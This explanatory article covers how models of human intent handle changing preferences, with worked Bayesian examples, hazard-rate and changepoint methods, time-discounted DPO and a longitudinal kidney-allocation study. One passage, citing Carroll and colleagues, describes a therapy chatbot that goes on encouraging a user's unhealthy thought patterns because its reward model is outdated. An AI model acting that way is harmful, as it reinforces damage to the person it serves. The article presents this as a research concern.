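# How models of human intent perform when people's preferences change, and how to detect reliance on outdated priors

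## What a human-intent model is and how preferences change

A human-intent model infers a person's goal or preference from behaviour, words or population data, and uses the result to predict what the person will do or to assist them. Recommender systems, assistive robots and chat assistants that keep a record of their users all rely on such models. These models run into difficulty when a person's preferences change. In *HorizonBench*, a benchmark for personal assistants, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) describe a user who likes open-ended, Socratic discussion led by questions. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks, but she never says so. She later asks the assistant whether it is better to be respected or liked. An assistant that replies in the Socratic style gives her the wrong kind of answer, even though it has correctly retrieved her stated preference.

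### Three common forms

Many robotics and cognitive-science models use Bayesian goal inference. The model holds a list of possible goals, gives each a probability, and shifts those probabilities according to how well each goal explains the person's actions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a full version, which also covers the person's beliefs about their surroundings. The part that concerns goals reduces to

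P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | g) × … × P(a_T | g)

where g is a goal, a₁ to a_T are the actions so far, and P(g) is the probability of the goal before any action. The likelihood of each action comes from a planner. For every goal, the model estimates what it would cost to reach that goal after each available action, and gives the action a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), so that a larger β describes a person who more reliably picks the efficient move. Suppose a person may want a mug or a book, with equal probability, and takes a step that has probability 0.8 if she wants the mug and 0.3 if she wants the book. The probability of the mug rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) adds that people can pursue one goal in several ways, so its robot averages the likelihood over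 all of them. The formula above contains a single g for the whole sequence, which means that early and late actions count as evidence about the same goal.

A predictor trained on past behaviour has no such list. Its developers collect choices, clicks or ratings and fit parameters that reproduce them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ask people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with each patient described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list. In their model, the log-odds of choosing patient A over patient B equal the sum, over all features F, of β_F × (A_F − B_F). The model represents the person only by the weights β_F. A reward model, which scores an AI system's behaviour by how far people would approve of it, applies the same idea at a larger scale, as does a recommender that predicts clicks.

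With a language model, the user's history can itself serve as the model of their intent. The assistant receives past conversations, or notes made from them, along with the new request. Everything specific to the user reaches it as text, and its parameters stay fixed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's health, location, routines and so on as a hidden state, and each message as partial, noisy evidence of that state. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory system in which every record has a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and a status (active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted at the user's request).

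### Where the prior sits

A prior is the model's estimate of a person's goal before the latest evidence. If most people who approach a table want the mug, a robot with that prior will guess better after one ambiguous step than a robot without it, and one odd movement will not mislead it. A static prior is one that the model uses as if the person's goal does not change. How it becomes outdated depends on where in the model it is.

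The prior may be stored as explicit probabilities, the P(g) of Bayesian inference, which a designer can read and change. When the person's goal changes, the old goal's probability is too high, and new evidence has to outweigh it. A uniform prior, which gives every goal the same probability, helps only briefly, because the result of each update becomes the prior for the next. After ten steps towards the mug, the robot's prior is no longer uniform. If a goal starts with zero probability, no behaviour can raise it, because each update multiplies the existing probability. The robot also can't infer a new goal that the designer left off the list.

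The prior held in a model's trained weights can't be read off as a number. It dates from the period when the developers gathered their data, and it becomes outdated for all users at once. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces this to an assumption of stationarity, which means that the rules of a process stay the same over time. Alignment methods adopt a particular set of values or preferences as a fixed target and so miss later changes in the user or in society. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn a reward model from a user, Charlie, at a time when he endorses unhealthy thought patterns, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would later have come to question them, because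 the reward model stays the same until it is retrained, whatever he says.

Individual entries in a user's history can go out of date while the rest remain accurate. Chao and colleagues imagine a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The two remarks do not contradict each other, but the cycling commute is now a poor basis for planning this week's travel. In a simpler case, a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland, which updates a single fact, where the user lives. The broken leg is harder to handle because a change in health invalidates a conclusion about travel, and no message links the two.

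Deleting old entries does not solve this. Lu and colleagues point out that overwriting erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one the user has merely asked the assistant to stop using. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt through their context alone, Run and Ding (2026) similarly argue that old context may become useful again when earlier conditions return.

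A system can hold priors in more than one place, and they can err in different directions. A chat assistant has weights shaped by what people in general want and a history of what this user wanted. In the opening case, if most chief executives like direct advice, the general prior would lead the assistant towards the right answer while the history would lead it away. If the user had instead developed an unusual taste, both would have led it away from the right answer.

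### Preference drift and its shapes

Preference drift is a change over time in what a person wants in the same situation. Carroll and colleagues write R_θ(s, a, s′) for the value that a person in state of mind θ gives to an AI system's action a, which leads from situation s to situation s′. If the person's state of mind changes from θ to θ′, R_θ(s, a, s′) and R_θ′(s, a, s′) can differ even though s, a and s′ are the same. Researchers who study data streams use a parallel notion, real concept drift, in which the probability of an answer y given an input x, P(y | x), changes.

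Drift can be abrupt, as when a new parent stops wanting late dinners from one week to the next. It can also be gradual, which the data-stream literature divides into two types. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines gradual drift in the narrow sense: the old and new patterns coexist for a while and the new one takes a growing share, as when a coffee drinker has tea one day in five, then three days in five. In incremental drift, a single pattern moves continuously, as when someone wants a little less sugar every month. From here on, "gradual" covers both types. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) also lists recurring drift, in which an earlier pattern returns after an interval, as when someone takes up running, drops it, and takes it up again.

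A preference can end without the user saying so. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which traces preferences through people's engagement with online content, describes diminishing preferences, where a user stops returning to a topic. This is easy to overlook because the record shows only what the user did. In Li and colleagues' scheme, one life event can also change several connected preferences. For example, a new diet affects the choice of restaurant, which in turn affects plans for an evening out. They record the date of a change separately from the date the user first expresses it, and between those dates the latest explicit statement on record is wrong.

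The cause of a change matters too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they already want from people whose values change through drift, volition or transformation. A diner who avoids a restaurant after reading its hygiene report has the same tastes as before, and a model with access to the report could have predicted the switch. If the diner has simply stopped enjoying meals out, there is no comparable fact for the model to look up.

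### What resembles drift

Three other events can produce the same surface sign, a person who chooses differently from before.

| Event | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference drift | What the person wants in the same situation | A user who liked open-ended discussion now wants direct advice on the same kind of question |
| Change of context | The situation, for one occasion or for a while | A user asks for oat milk in this delivery only |
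| Noisy answer | Nothing lasting; the answer varies | A tired participant reverses a choice made an hour ago |
| Covariate shift | Which situations arise | A user asks about tax instead of travel, and wants from each what they always did |

In covariate shift, the distribution of a predictor's inputs, or covariates, P(x), changes but P(y | x) does not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. It may fail in the rain, even though what counts as a car hasn't changed. A preference model can fail in the same way on unfamiliar requests, and it should then learn about those requests while keeping what it has learned about familiar ones. To tell covariate shift from drift, a tester has to compare answers to the same question at two times.

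Repeating questions also helps distinguish noise from drift. Keswani and colleagues asked each participant some of the same kidney comparisons twice within a session and again in every session. When a participant reverses an answer within a session, fatigue or inattention is a more likely cause than a new moral view. A reversal that persists across sessions is more likely to reflect drift. One changed answer is not enough to show drift, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count one-off random deviations as concept drift.

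The line between drift and context is less firm, because it depends on what the model counts as part of the situation. If c stands for some circumstance, then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) × P(c | x)

so P(y | x) can change merely because c has become more or less common. Take the chief executive, and suppose that she wants a direct answer to a given question 20% of the time before her appointment and 90% of the time after it. A model that takes her job as an input can cover both periods with one unchanging rule. A model that sees only her question meets a jump from 20% to 90%, which looks exactly like drift. Barboza and colleagues warn that when the circumstance goes unobserved, observational data alone cannot show whether the underlying rule has stayed the same, and they name user preferences as something that many unmeasured factors may drive. The workable convention is to hold fixed the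 request and its immediate setting, and to count a lasting change in the wanted response as drift. On that convention the chief executive has drifted. The cyclist with the broken leg probably has not, since the liking for cycling may be intact, but the right travel plan is different all the same. A model that deletes the liking will be wrong again once the leg heals.

### Overfitting, robustness and how to measure them

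An overfitted model has learned the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. A model that overfits to past preferences treats a person's earlier choices as permanent, so it loses accuracy once the person changes. The usual check, testing on held-out data, will not reveal this if the data comes from the same period, because the old preference is still correct there. A model that is robust to change updates its estimate when a preference changes and otherwise keeps it. Run and Ding note that a policy that uses only recent evidence can excel when conditions drift one way and never return, and that a policy that keeps all evidence can excel when conditions are stable or recur.

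Tests therefore need both changed items, which ask about preferences that have changed since the person first showed them, and unchanged items, which ask about preferences that have not. The current preference normally counts as correct on changed items, but this is a choice and is sometimes contestable. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. A test that counts ordering the food as correct favors Alice's current preference over her earlier one.

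The changed-unchanged gap is accuracy on changed items minus accuracy on unchanged items. An old-value error is a wrong answer that matches the person's earlier preference, and the old-value rate is the share of wrong answers that are old-value errors. For example, if a model answers 70 of 100 unchanged items correctly and 50 of 100 changed ones, the gap is −20 points. If 30 of the 50 wrong answers on changed items match the earlier preference, the old-value rate for those items is 60%. If each question has five options, including the old preference as a wrong answer, errors spread evenly over the four wrong options would give a rate of 25%. Both measures are needed because changed items may just be harder, which would produce a gap even if the model didn't rely on earlier preferences, and a model that makes only two errors can have an old-value rate of 100% while serving its user well.

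The recovery lag is the number of observations or turns between a change and the model's correct response to it. One correct response may be luck, so in Run and Ding's version, a model has recovered only when its average performance over several steps reaches a set fraction of what the best policy for the new conditions would achieve. An average lag over the models that recover leaves out those that never do, so a tester has to report their share separately.

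A false update occurs when a model revises its inferred preference although the person's preference has not changed, for example by setting up a standing order for oat milk after the single delivery. It corresponds to a false alarm in drift detection, where Cerqueira and colleagues describe how a detector that waits for more data is generally more accurate but detects changes later. Human-intent models face the same trade-off, since one that adopts every new signal has almost no recovery lag but makes many false updates, while one that never revises makes no false updates but never recovers. A model can make this trade-off explicit by assuming a hazard rate, which is the probability that the goal changes at any given step.

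## Why assuming a fixed goal delays adaptation

When a model treats a person's goal as fixed, the more evidence it gathers before the goal changes, the longer it takes to recover afterward. A simple example with two goals shows this.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose again that a person at a table wants either a mug or a book. Dividing the Bayesian formula for the mug by the same formula for the book gives the odds of the mug:

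P(mug | a₁, …, a_T) / P(book | a₁, …, a_T) = [P(mug) / P(book)] × [P(a₁ | mug) / P(a₁ | book)] × … × [P(a_T | mug) / P(a_T | book)]

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If L_T is the natural logarithm of the odds after T actions, and w_T = ln[P(a_T | mug) / P(a_T | book)] is the evidence in the latest action, then

L_T = L_(T−1) + w_T

A positive L favours the mug, a negative L favours the book, and zero means even odds.

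Suppose a model assumes that a person has one fixed goal, either a mug or a book, and that each step she takes is towards that goal with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2. Each step towards the mug then adds ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log odds that she wants the mug, and each step towards the book subtracts the same amount. Starting from even odds, 20 steps in a row towards the mug bring the log odds to 27.7, which means odds of about 1.1 trillion to one. If she then decides she wants the book and every later step goes towards it, the log odds are still 13.9 after ten of these steps, or about a million to one in favour of the mug. The odds are even after 20 steps, and the model favours the book only after the 21st.

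The total is the same whatever the order of the steps, so the model gives the same estimate for a person who switched from the mug to the book, one who switched the other way, and one who wavered throughout. This is not a defect if the goal never changes, because early steps are then as informative as late ones and no other rule makes better use of them.

In practice, the steps after the change would be mixed, with about 80% towards the book (the new goal) and 20% towards the mug (the old one). The mug's lead would then shrink by only 0.6 steps per observation on average, so a lead of 20 would take about 33 observations to cancel. But the same noise also slows the build-up of that lead. After n noisy observations, the mug's lead averages 0.6n, and cancelling it takes about n more. A model that assumes a fixed goal therefore takes roughly as long to adapt as the person held the old preference.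 After a week of observations it needs about another week, and after a year it needs about another year.

### What a hazard rate changes

A model with a hazard rate H allows for a switch before it looks at each new action. If the probability of the mug was p after the last action, it becomes p(1 − H) + (1 − p)H, because either the person wanted the mug and still does, or she wanted the book and has switched. Only then does the model add the new evidence. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, wrote this rule in log-odds:

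L_T = ψ(L_(T−1), H) + w_T

ψ(L, H) = L + ln[(1 − H)/H + exp(−L)] − ln[(1 − H)/H + exp(L)]

With H = 0, the last two terms cancel, leaving the fixed-goal sum. With H = 0.5, earlier evidence has no effect. Between these values, the belief the model carries from one step to the next cannot exceed ln[(1 − H)/H]. For H = 0.05, which means expecting a change about once in 20 observations, this limit is ln 19, or 2.94, little more than two steps of evidence.

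In the example, 20 steps towards the mug now raise the log-odds to only 4.04. At that level, the allowance for a switch lowers the log-odds by 1.39 before each step, and another step towards the mug raises them by the same amount. Before the first step towards the book, the allowance lowers the log-odds to 2.66, and the step then subtracts 1.39, leaving 1.27. Before the second, the allowance lowers them to 1.11, and the step brings them to −0.27, which favours the book.

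| Steps towards the book, after 20 towards the mug | Log-odds of mug, fixed goal | Probability of mug, fixed goal | Log-odds of mug, H = 0.05 | Probability of mug, H = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.7 | above 0.999999 | 4.04 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 26.3 | above 0.999999 | 1.27 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 25.0 | above 0.999999 | −0.27 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 23.6 | above 0.999999 | −1.63 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.50 | −4.04 | 0.02 |
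| 21 | −1.39 | 0.20 | −4.04 | 0.02 |

Because of the ceiling, two contrary steps in a row are enough, however long the history. If the steps after the change are noisy, getting two in a row takes an average of (1 + 0.8)/0.8², or about 2.8 observations.

However, two misleading steps in a row also make this model switch to the wrong goal. A person who still wants the mug steps towards the book 20% of the time, so the average wait for two such steps in a row is (1 + 0.2)/0.2² = 30 observations. A single step towards the mug then restores the right answer, but for a while the belief is weak enough for one more stray step to overturn it. Over a long period in which the goal doesn't change, this model gives the wrong answer after about 6% of observations, while the fixed-goal model is almost never wrong.

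Lowering the hazard rate makes false updates rarer but recovery slower. At H = 0.01, the model needs three contrary actions in a row to recover, and a run of three misleading actions occurs about once in 155 observations. Stronger evidence reduces this tradeoff. If each action fitted the true goal 99% of the time, one contrary action would outweigh the ceiling at H = 0.05, and misleading actions would be rare. A plain statement such as "I've stopped eating meat" is closer to this kind of evidence than a skipped steak is.

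The length of the lag determines how much accuracy a model loses. Suppose each model infers a person's goal after each of 100 noisy observations, and the goal changes after the fiftieth. On average, the fixed-goal model gets about one of the first 50 answers wrong and about 45 of the last 50. The model with a hazard rate of H = 0.05 gets about three wrong before the change and five after it. If the goal had never changed, this model would have made about five more errors than the fixed-goal model over the 100 observations. The fixed-goal model would therefore score higher on a test that used only the first 50 observations.

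### How people follow changing goals and signals

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) added the hazard rate to models of goal inference and compared their predictions with human judgments. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked places and rated how likely each destination was. One model assumed a single fixed goal. A second let the goal change after each action with probability γ, which made it identical to the first when γ = 0. Across 99 short animations, the fixed-goal model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.82 and the changing-goal model's at 0.97.

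The difference between the models came mostly from a few paths. In one, the dot went around a wall when it could have taken a shortcut through a gap, which suggested destination A, and then turned clearly towards B. Participants switched to B, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A because of all the earlier movement. When a second group watched whole paths and judged what the dot had been heading for at an earlier moment, their judgments had a correlation of 0.57 with the fixed-goal model and 0.95 with the changing-goal model.

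The fitted parameters suggest a second drawback of assuming a fixed goal. A model that can't represent a change of mind has to treat a turn as erratic movement. In one experiment by Baker and colleagues, the fixed-goal model fitted best when β, the parameter for how reliably a person picks the efficient move, was 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model. A lower β makes every action weaker evidence of the person's goal, so fitting a fixed-goal model to people who change their minds makes it slower to infer anyone's goal.

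Their third experiment supported neither model. Participants saw several trips by the same agent, some of which passed through the same intermediate point, and predicted its route from a new starting place. They inferred that the agent regularly stopped there, like someone who always buys groceries before going home. The changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicted more of them. Its correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.54, while a model with subgoals reached 0.96. All these figures measure agreement with human observers in simple mazes, not accuracy about what a person wants.

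Glaze and colleagues tested accuracy directly, though with signals instead of goals. In one task, 48 people guessed which of two sources had produced each dot in a series, while the source switched at a rate that varied from block to block. When the evidence was weak, participants in blocks with rare switches were right on 50% of trials where the source had just switched and 81% of other trials. In blocks with frequent switches, they were right on 74% and 57%, respectively. When the evidence was strong, the switching rate made almost no difference.

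In a second task, 13 people reported the final direction of a cloud of moving dots that sometimes reversed. In sessions where reversals were rare and the motion faint, participants were right only 7% of the time if they had seen the new direction for less than 300 milliseconds. Guessing would have given 50%, so they were mostly reporting the old direction. In sessions with frequent reversals, they were right 40% of the time. People too, then, are slow to adjust to a change after a long stable period, which is sensible when changes are rare.

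Participants learned the switching rates imperfectly, overestimating low rates and underestimating high ones. In *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, participants behaved as if the hazard rate were 0.19 in one condition and 0.12 in another. In the 0.12 condition, they were more accurate in blocks where reversals were rare and less accurate in blocks where reversals were frequent, so no single hazard rate suits every person or period.

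### Detecting the change point

The two-goal rule needs a list of goals. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a more general method, which tracks how long the current pattern has lasted, called the run length. At each step the run either grows by one or ends, and the hazard rate is the probability that it ends. This rate may depend on the run length. If changes are equally likely at every step and come every λ steps on average, the rate is 1/λ.

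The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length. When a new observation arrives, it calculates how well the data from each run alone would have predicted it. It multiplies each run's probability by that figure, moves a share H of the result to a new run of length zero, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It then predicts the next observation by averaging the predictions from all runs, weighted by their probabilities.

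Suppose someone orders coffee 20 times and then tea twice. The model starts each run with a uniform prior on how often she chooses tea, and the chance that a new run begins at any order is 5% (H = 0.05). For simplicity, suppose also that before the first tea it puts all its probability on the 20 coffees being a single run. That run gives tea a probability of 1/22, and a new run gives it 1/2. After the first tea, the probability that a new run has begun rises from 5% to 37%. After the second it is 83%, and the model gives tea a probability of 0.63 for the next order. A model that pools all 22 orders gives tea a probability of only 0.125, and would reach one half only after 20 teas in a row, counting the first two.

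Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements from a drilled well, share prices and the dates of coal-mine disasters, so their results are not direct evidence about preferences. Their derivation also assumes that the parameters before and after a change are independent. Applied to a person's preferences, this means the model starts each new run from the general prior and keeps nothing from the old one. That is wasteful when a change is small, and worse when drift is recurring, because the model has to relearn a preference it had already learned.

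### Discounting old data

A simpler remedy is to give older evidence less weight. This requires only the date of each observation, so it is easy to apply to the large sets of human comparisons that developers use to train language models. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training a language model on pairs of responses, where people preferred one response in each pair. They call their version non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO).

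The method starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns a reward r(x, a) to each response a to a prompt x. The probability that people prefer a to a′ is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where the logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 1.39 gives 0.8. The model does not account for changes over time, so if people's preferences reverse halfway through data collection, the data look as if they came from one population that contradicts itself. Son and colleagues note that standard methods treat this contradiction as label noise, much as the fixed-goal model treated a turn in the maze as an erratic step.

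Their first change is to let the reward depend on time, r(x, a, t), without assuming how it varies. To estimate the reward at the present time T, they use all the comparisons but give older ones less weight. A comparison from time t has weight γ^(T−t−1) in the training loss, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the one in the maze study). With γ = 0.95, the newest comparison has weight 1, one from about 14 steps earlier has half that, and one from 50 steps earlier has 0.08.

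The last step comes from ordinary DPO, which uses no separate reward model. It replaces the reward with τ ln[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)]. Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to response a, π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference copy, and τ controls how far the two may diverge. Training therefore directly raises the probability of preferred responses, especially those that people preferred recently. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

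#### The guarantee

The theorem of Son and colleagues bounds regret, the expected reward that the trained model loses relative to the best model for present preferences. It assumes a known upper limit B, called the variation budget, on the total distance that the true preference parameters move over the period. If the discount is γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), regret is at most of order d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of parameters. Methods that assume fixed preferences achieve order n^(−1/2) when preferences are in fact fixed. Sixteen times as much data therefore divides the bound by four when preferences are fixed, but only by two when they may drift within a given budget.

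The theorem assumes that n grows in step with T, so the bound shrinks only if the budget B grows more slowly than the square root of T. If people keep changing at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to T, and the bound gets worse as data accumulates. The proof also requires enough comparisons at every time step and covers only a simple class of models, not the full language models in the experiments.

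#### The experiments

For those experiments, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023, on data spread over 100 time steps. In one set, they labelled 10,000 comparisons, using one reward model before a change at step 51, 66 or 81 and a different one after it. They then tested whether the trained model agreed with the second reward model. When the change came late and affected most comparisons, NS-DPO beat the stationary methods by up to 20 percentage points. Much of this gain comes from the weighting. With a change at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but at γ = 0.95 they carry about 65% of the total weight.

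Another dataset simulated gradual drift by moving the labels step by step from survey answers in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO was right on more than 60% of test pairs, compared with about 55% for the stationary methods. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference when training with ordinary DPO.

These results show that discounting works when someone knows the date of every comparison and roughly when preferences changed. In a third set of experiments, which switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the formula for γ included the change point, which a developer with real data would not know. In small synthetic tests, though, accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so a rough guess may often be enough. A sliding window, which drops everything older than a cut-off, was more sensitive to its setting.

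### What discounting loses

When nothing has changed, old data is still valid, and discounting it discards useful information. For an average with weights that shrink by a factor γ per step, the effective amount of data approaches (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) steps, which is 39 at γ = 0.95. With a hundred steps of data, the random error of the estimate is then about 1.6 times as large as it would be without discounting. The effective amount is still 39 after a thousand steps, so the estimate eventually stops improving as data accumulates.

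Son and colleagues found no such loss, as NS-DPO matched DPO on data without drift. That is less surprising given that they had about 100 comparisons per time step, so 39 steps' worth still leaves several thousand, and that a test on 500 pairs would miss a difference of a point or two. An assistant that gets perhaps one informative choice a day from a single user would have about 39 choices to learn from.

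Discounting also reacts more slowly than a hazard rate that sounds equivalent. With γ = 0.95 in the mug example, each step keeps 95% of the old log-odds. After 20 steps towards the mug, the total is 17.8, and it takes ten steps towards the book to change the answer, compared with two for a hazard rate of 0.05. This is because a discount removes the same fraction of the log-odds at every step, whereas the hazard rule removes a larger fraction when belief is strong. Designers of robot goal filters also complain that the speed of forgetting has to be tuned by hand, so *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) models a goal that can switch.

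A person's preferences also rarely all change at once. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, point out that uniform discounting makes a system lose what it learned about both brevity and accuracy, so it has to learn the accuracy preference again. They study systems that choose one of several responses for a user and see feedback only on that choice. Such a system has a problem that the mug example lacks, because it stops trying alternatives once it is confident and may never gather the evidence that the user would now prefer something else.

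The paper proves that if a policy does not adapt after a shift, its dynamic regret (total loss measured against the best choice at each moment) grows in proportion to the number of interactions. It also proves that no fixed rate of trying alternatives keeps losses low for both stable and changing users, which is the same trade-off as in the choice of H. The paper's method compares each prediction error with the user's recent average and, if the error is unusually large, restores uncertainty only about the features involved in that error.

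Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this by artificially altering some users' preferences in a dataset of 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models. With moderate drift, their method beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it matched a system that always picks the option with the highest current estimate. On this data, an outdated prior was worse than none, since models that never updated after deployment scored 0.480 and random choice scored 0.537.

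### When the person is learning

Behaviour can also change while the goal stays the same, because the person is learning how to reach it or what she likes. Giles and Chan (2020) simulated such people in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* and examined how much an observer could infer from them.

Their simplest case has two buttons. One usually yields an apple and the other a banana, but with some probability ε the outcomes swap. An expert who knows the odds presses the button for her favourite fruit. As ε approaches one half, the buttons become interchangeable and her choice no longer indicates which fruit she prefers. A beginner knows nothing about the buttons, so her first press is uninformative. But if she gets a banana and then presses the same button again, she probably likes bananas, and if she switches, she probably prefers apples. This inference works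 at any ε. A model that assumes a fixed policy cannot use this information, because it comes from how her behaviour changes.

In a small grid world with 25 possible sets of preferences, learners revealed more about their preferences than experts when both acted noisily (β = 2), but experts revealed more when both chose carefully (β = 10). Even after 181 demonstrations, an observer who mistook a learner for an expert gave the true preferences a probability barely above the initial 4%. One who mistook an expert for a learner did about as badly. Observers who knew roughly how the person learned did better. In one case, observers with a range of wrong settings for the learning rule still gave the true preferences a probability of at least 20%.

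Giles and Chan worked only with simulated learners, and they name experiments with real people as the next step. Their result still matters for any model with a hazard rate, because such a model could misclassify a beginner's switch from one button to the other as a change of goal, when the switch is evidence of a steady liking for apples.

### How far the theory reaches

The derivations show that a system which multiplies likelihoods under one unchanging goal must recover more slowly the more data it has processed, but they don't show which systems do this. If developers retrain a recommender every week on the last month of clicks, it has a built-in sliding window, whatever its model assumes. A language model that reads a user's history carries out no explicit update, and its training may have taught it to favour recent messages, frequent ones or neither. Run and Ding list a theory of agents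 that adapt through a limited and partly outdated context among their field's open problems, so the recovery lag of such systems has to be measured.

Theory also can't supply the hazard rate. A constant rate assumes that a change is as likely the day after the last one as ten years later, but illness, parenthood or a new job can alter several preferences within weeks. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, drop the constant rate and train a small network to estimate the current goal from the history of observations. They report that it predicts held-out behaviour better than earlier methods did. But such a network learns from its training data when goals tend to switch, and that pattern may become outdated.

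A formula also can't determine what a surprising action means. The same turn in a maze may be a mistake, a change of goal, a stop on the way to the original goal, or a result of learning something new, and a model can only infer explanations its designer included. Adding explanations helps when the right one is among them, but a more flexible model can also do worse, as in the third maze experiment and the case of the expert mistaken for a learner. The right prior for each explanation and the right hazard rate depend on how often people's preferences change and how much of the apparent change is noise.

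## Studies that follow people over time

To learn how often preferences change, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions more than once. Two recent datasets contain such repeated answers, one collected over about a week and the other over 13 weeks. Records of what people play and buy cover much longer periods, but they show less clearly why behaviour changed.

### Repeated choices about kidneys

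Keswani and colleagues ran their kidney-allocation study in up to five online sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. Each session contained 60 comparisons between two patients. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that participants would not recognise them. In the two easiest of these six, one patient had the advantage on seven of the eight features, while in the two hardest each patient had the advantage on four.

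Response stability is the fraction of times a participant gave her more common answer to a repeated comparison. It ranges from 0.5 to 1. On average, participants departed from their more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when more features conflicted. By comparison, someone who answered by tossing a coin at each of six presentations would depart from her more common answer about 34% of the time.

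The 6–20% range is not a rate of preference change, because response stability doesn't distinguish lasting reversals from wavering. A participant who chose patient A in the first half of the study and patient B in the second half has a response stability of 0.5, and so does one who alternated between them throughout. Comparing the two answers from each session could have separated same-day wavering from lasting reversals, but the measure pools them.

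Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it was greater when participants weighed more features, took longer to answer or faced a comparison that was close by their own standards. However, people whose preferences never change would also often contradict themselves on close comparisons. In the log-odds model that the researchers fitted, a patient who scores 3 points higher than the other is chosen 95% of the time, while one who scores 0.2 points higher is chosen only 55% of the time.

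A second measure, model stability, looks for changes in how participants decided. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and had every model predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. For any two sessions, model stability is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. Sixty answers give only rough estimates of eight weights, so the models from two sessions would disagree somewhat even if the participant had not changed. That error should not grow with the time between sessions, but the disagreement did (the rank correlation between model stability and elapsed time was −0.12). This weak correlation is the study's most direct sign of drift.

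### Four groups and two explanations

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models fitted to each session | Participants | What happened across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few important features and relied on fewer still |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then relied on fewer |
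| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features throughout, with large shifts in their weights |

The large shifts in the last group call for some caution. The researchers measured them as a running total of squared changes, which can only rise, so the increase from session to session means little by itself. The total was also high compared with the other groups, which is more informative. Participants in this group answered faster than those with unstable answers and stable models, which is consistent with either hasty answering or changing values.

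Unstable participants were harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 0.16 higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. They also trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's pooled answers. It did worse than the small network for all four groups, and the difference between the same two groups was 0.05. Inconsistent answers raise the error of any predictor, even an up-to-date one, so these differences do not show that the models had become outdated.

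In another analysis that comes closer to that question, the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on the later ones. For the least stable group, error rose with the number of questions since training when models were trained on session one, three or four. For models trained on session two, the rise fell just short of statistical significance. The increases were modest. For models trained on the first session, the fitted coefficients (taking natural logarithms) give this group an error of about 27% ten questions after training and 31% after 240, compared with about 15% and 17% for the most stable group.

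The data cannot show why people changed. Suppose a participant weighs six features in the first session and two in the last, a larger drop than the one seen in both groups with stable answers. She may be tired and taking a shortcut, and then a model should keep to what it learned from the first session. Or practice may have helped her work out what matters to her, which would make the last session the better guide. Her 60 answers would be the same either way, so analyzing them cannot separate the two explanations.

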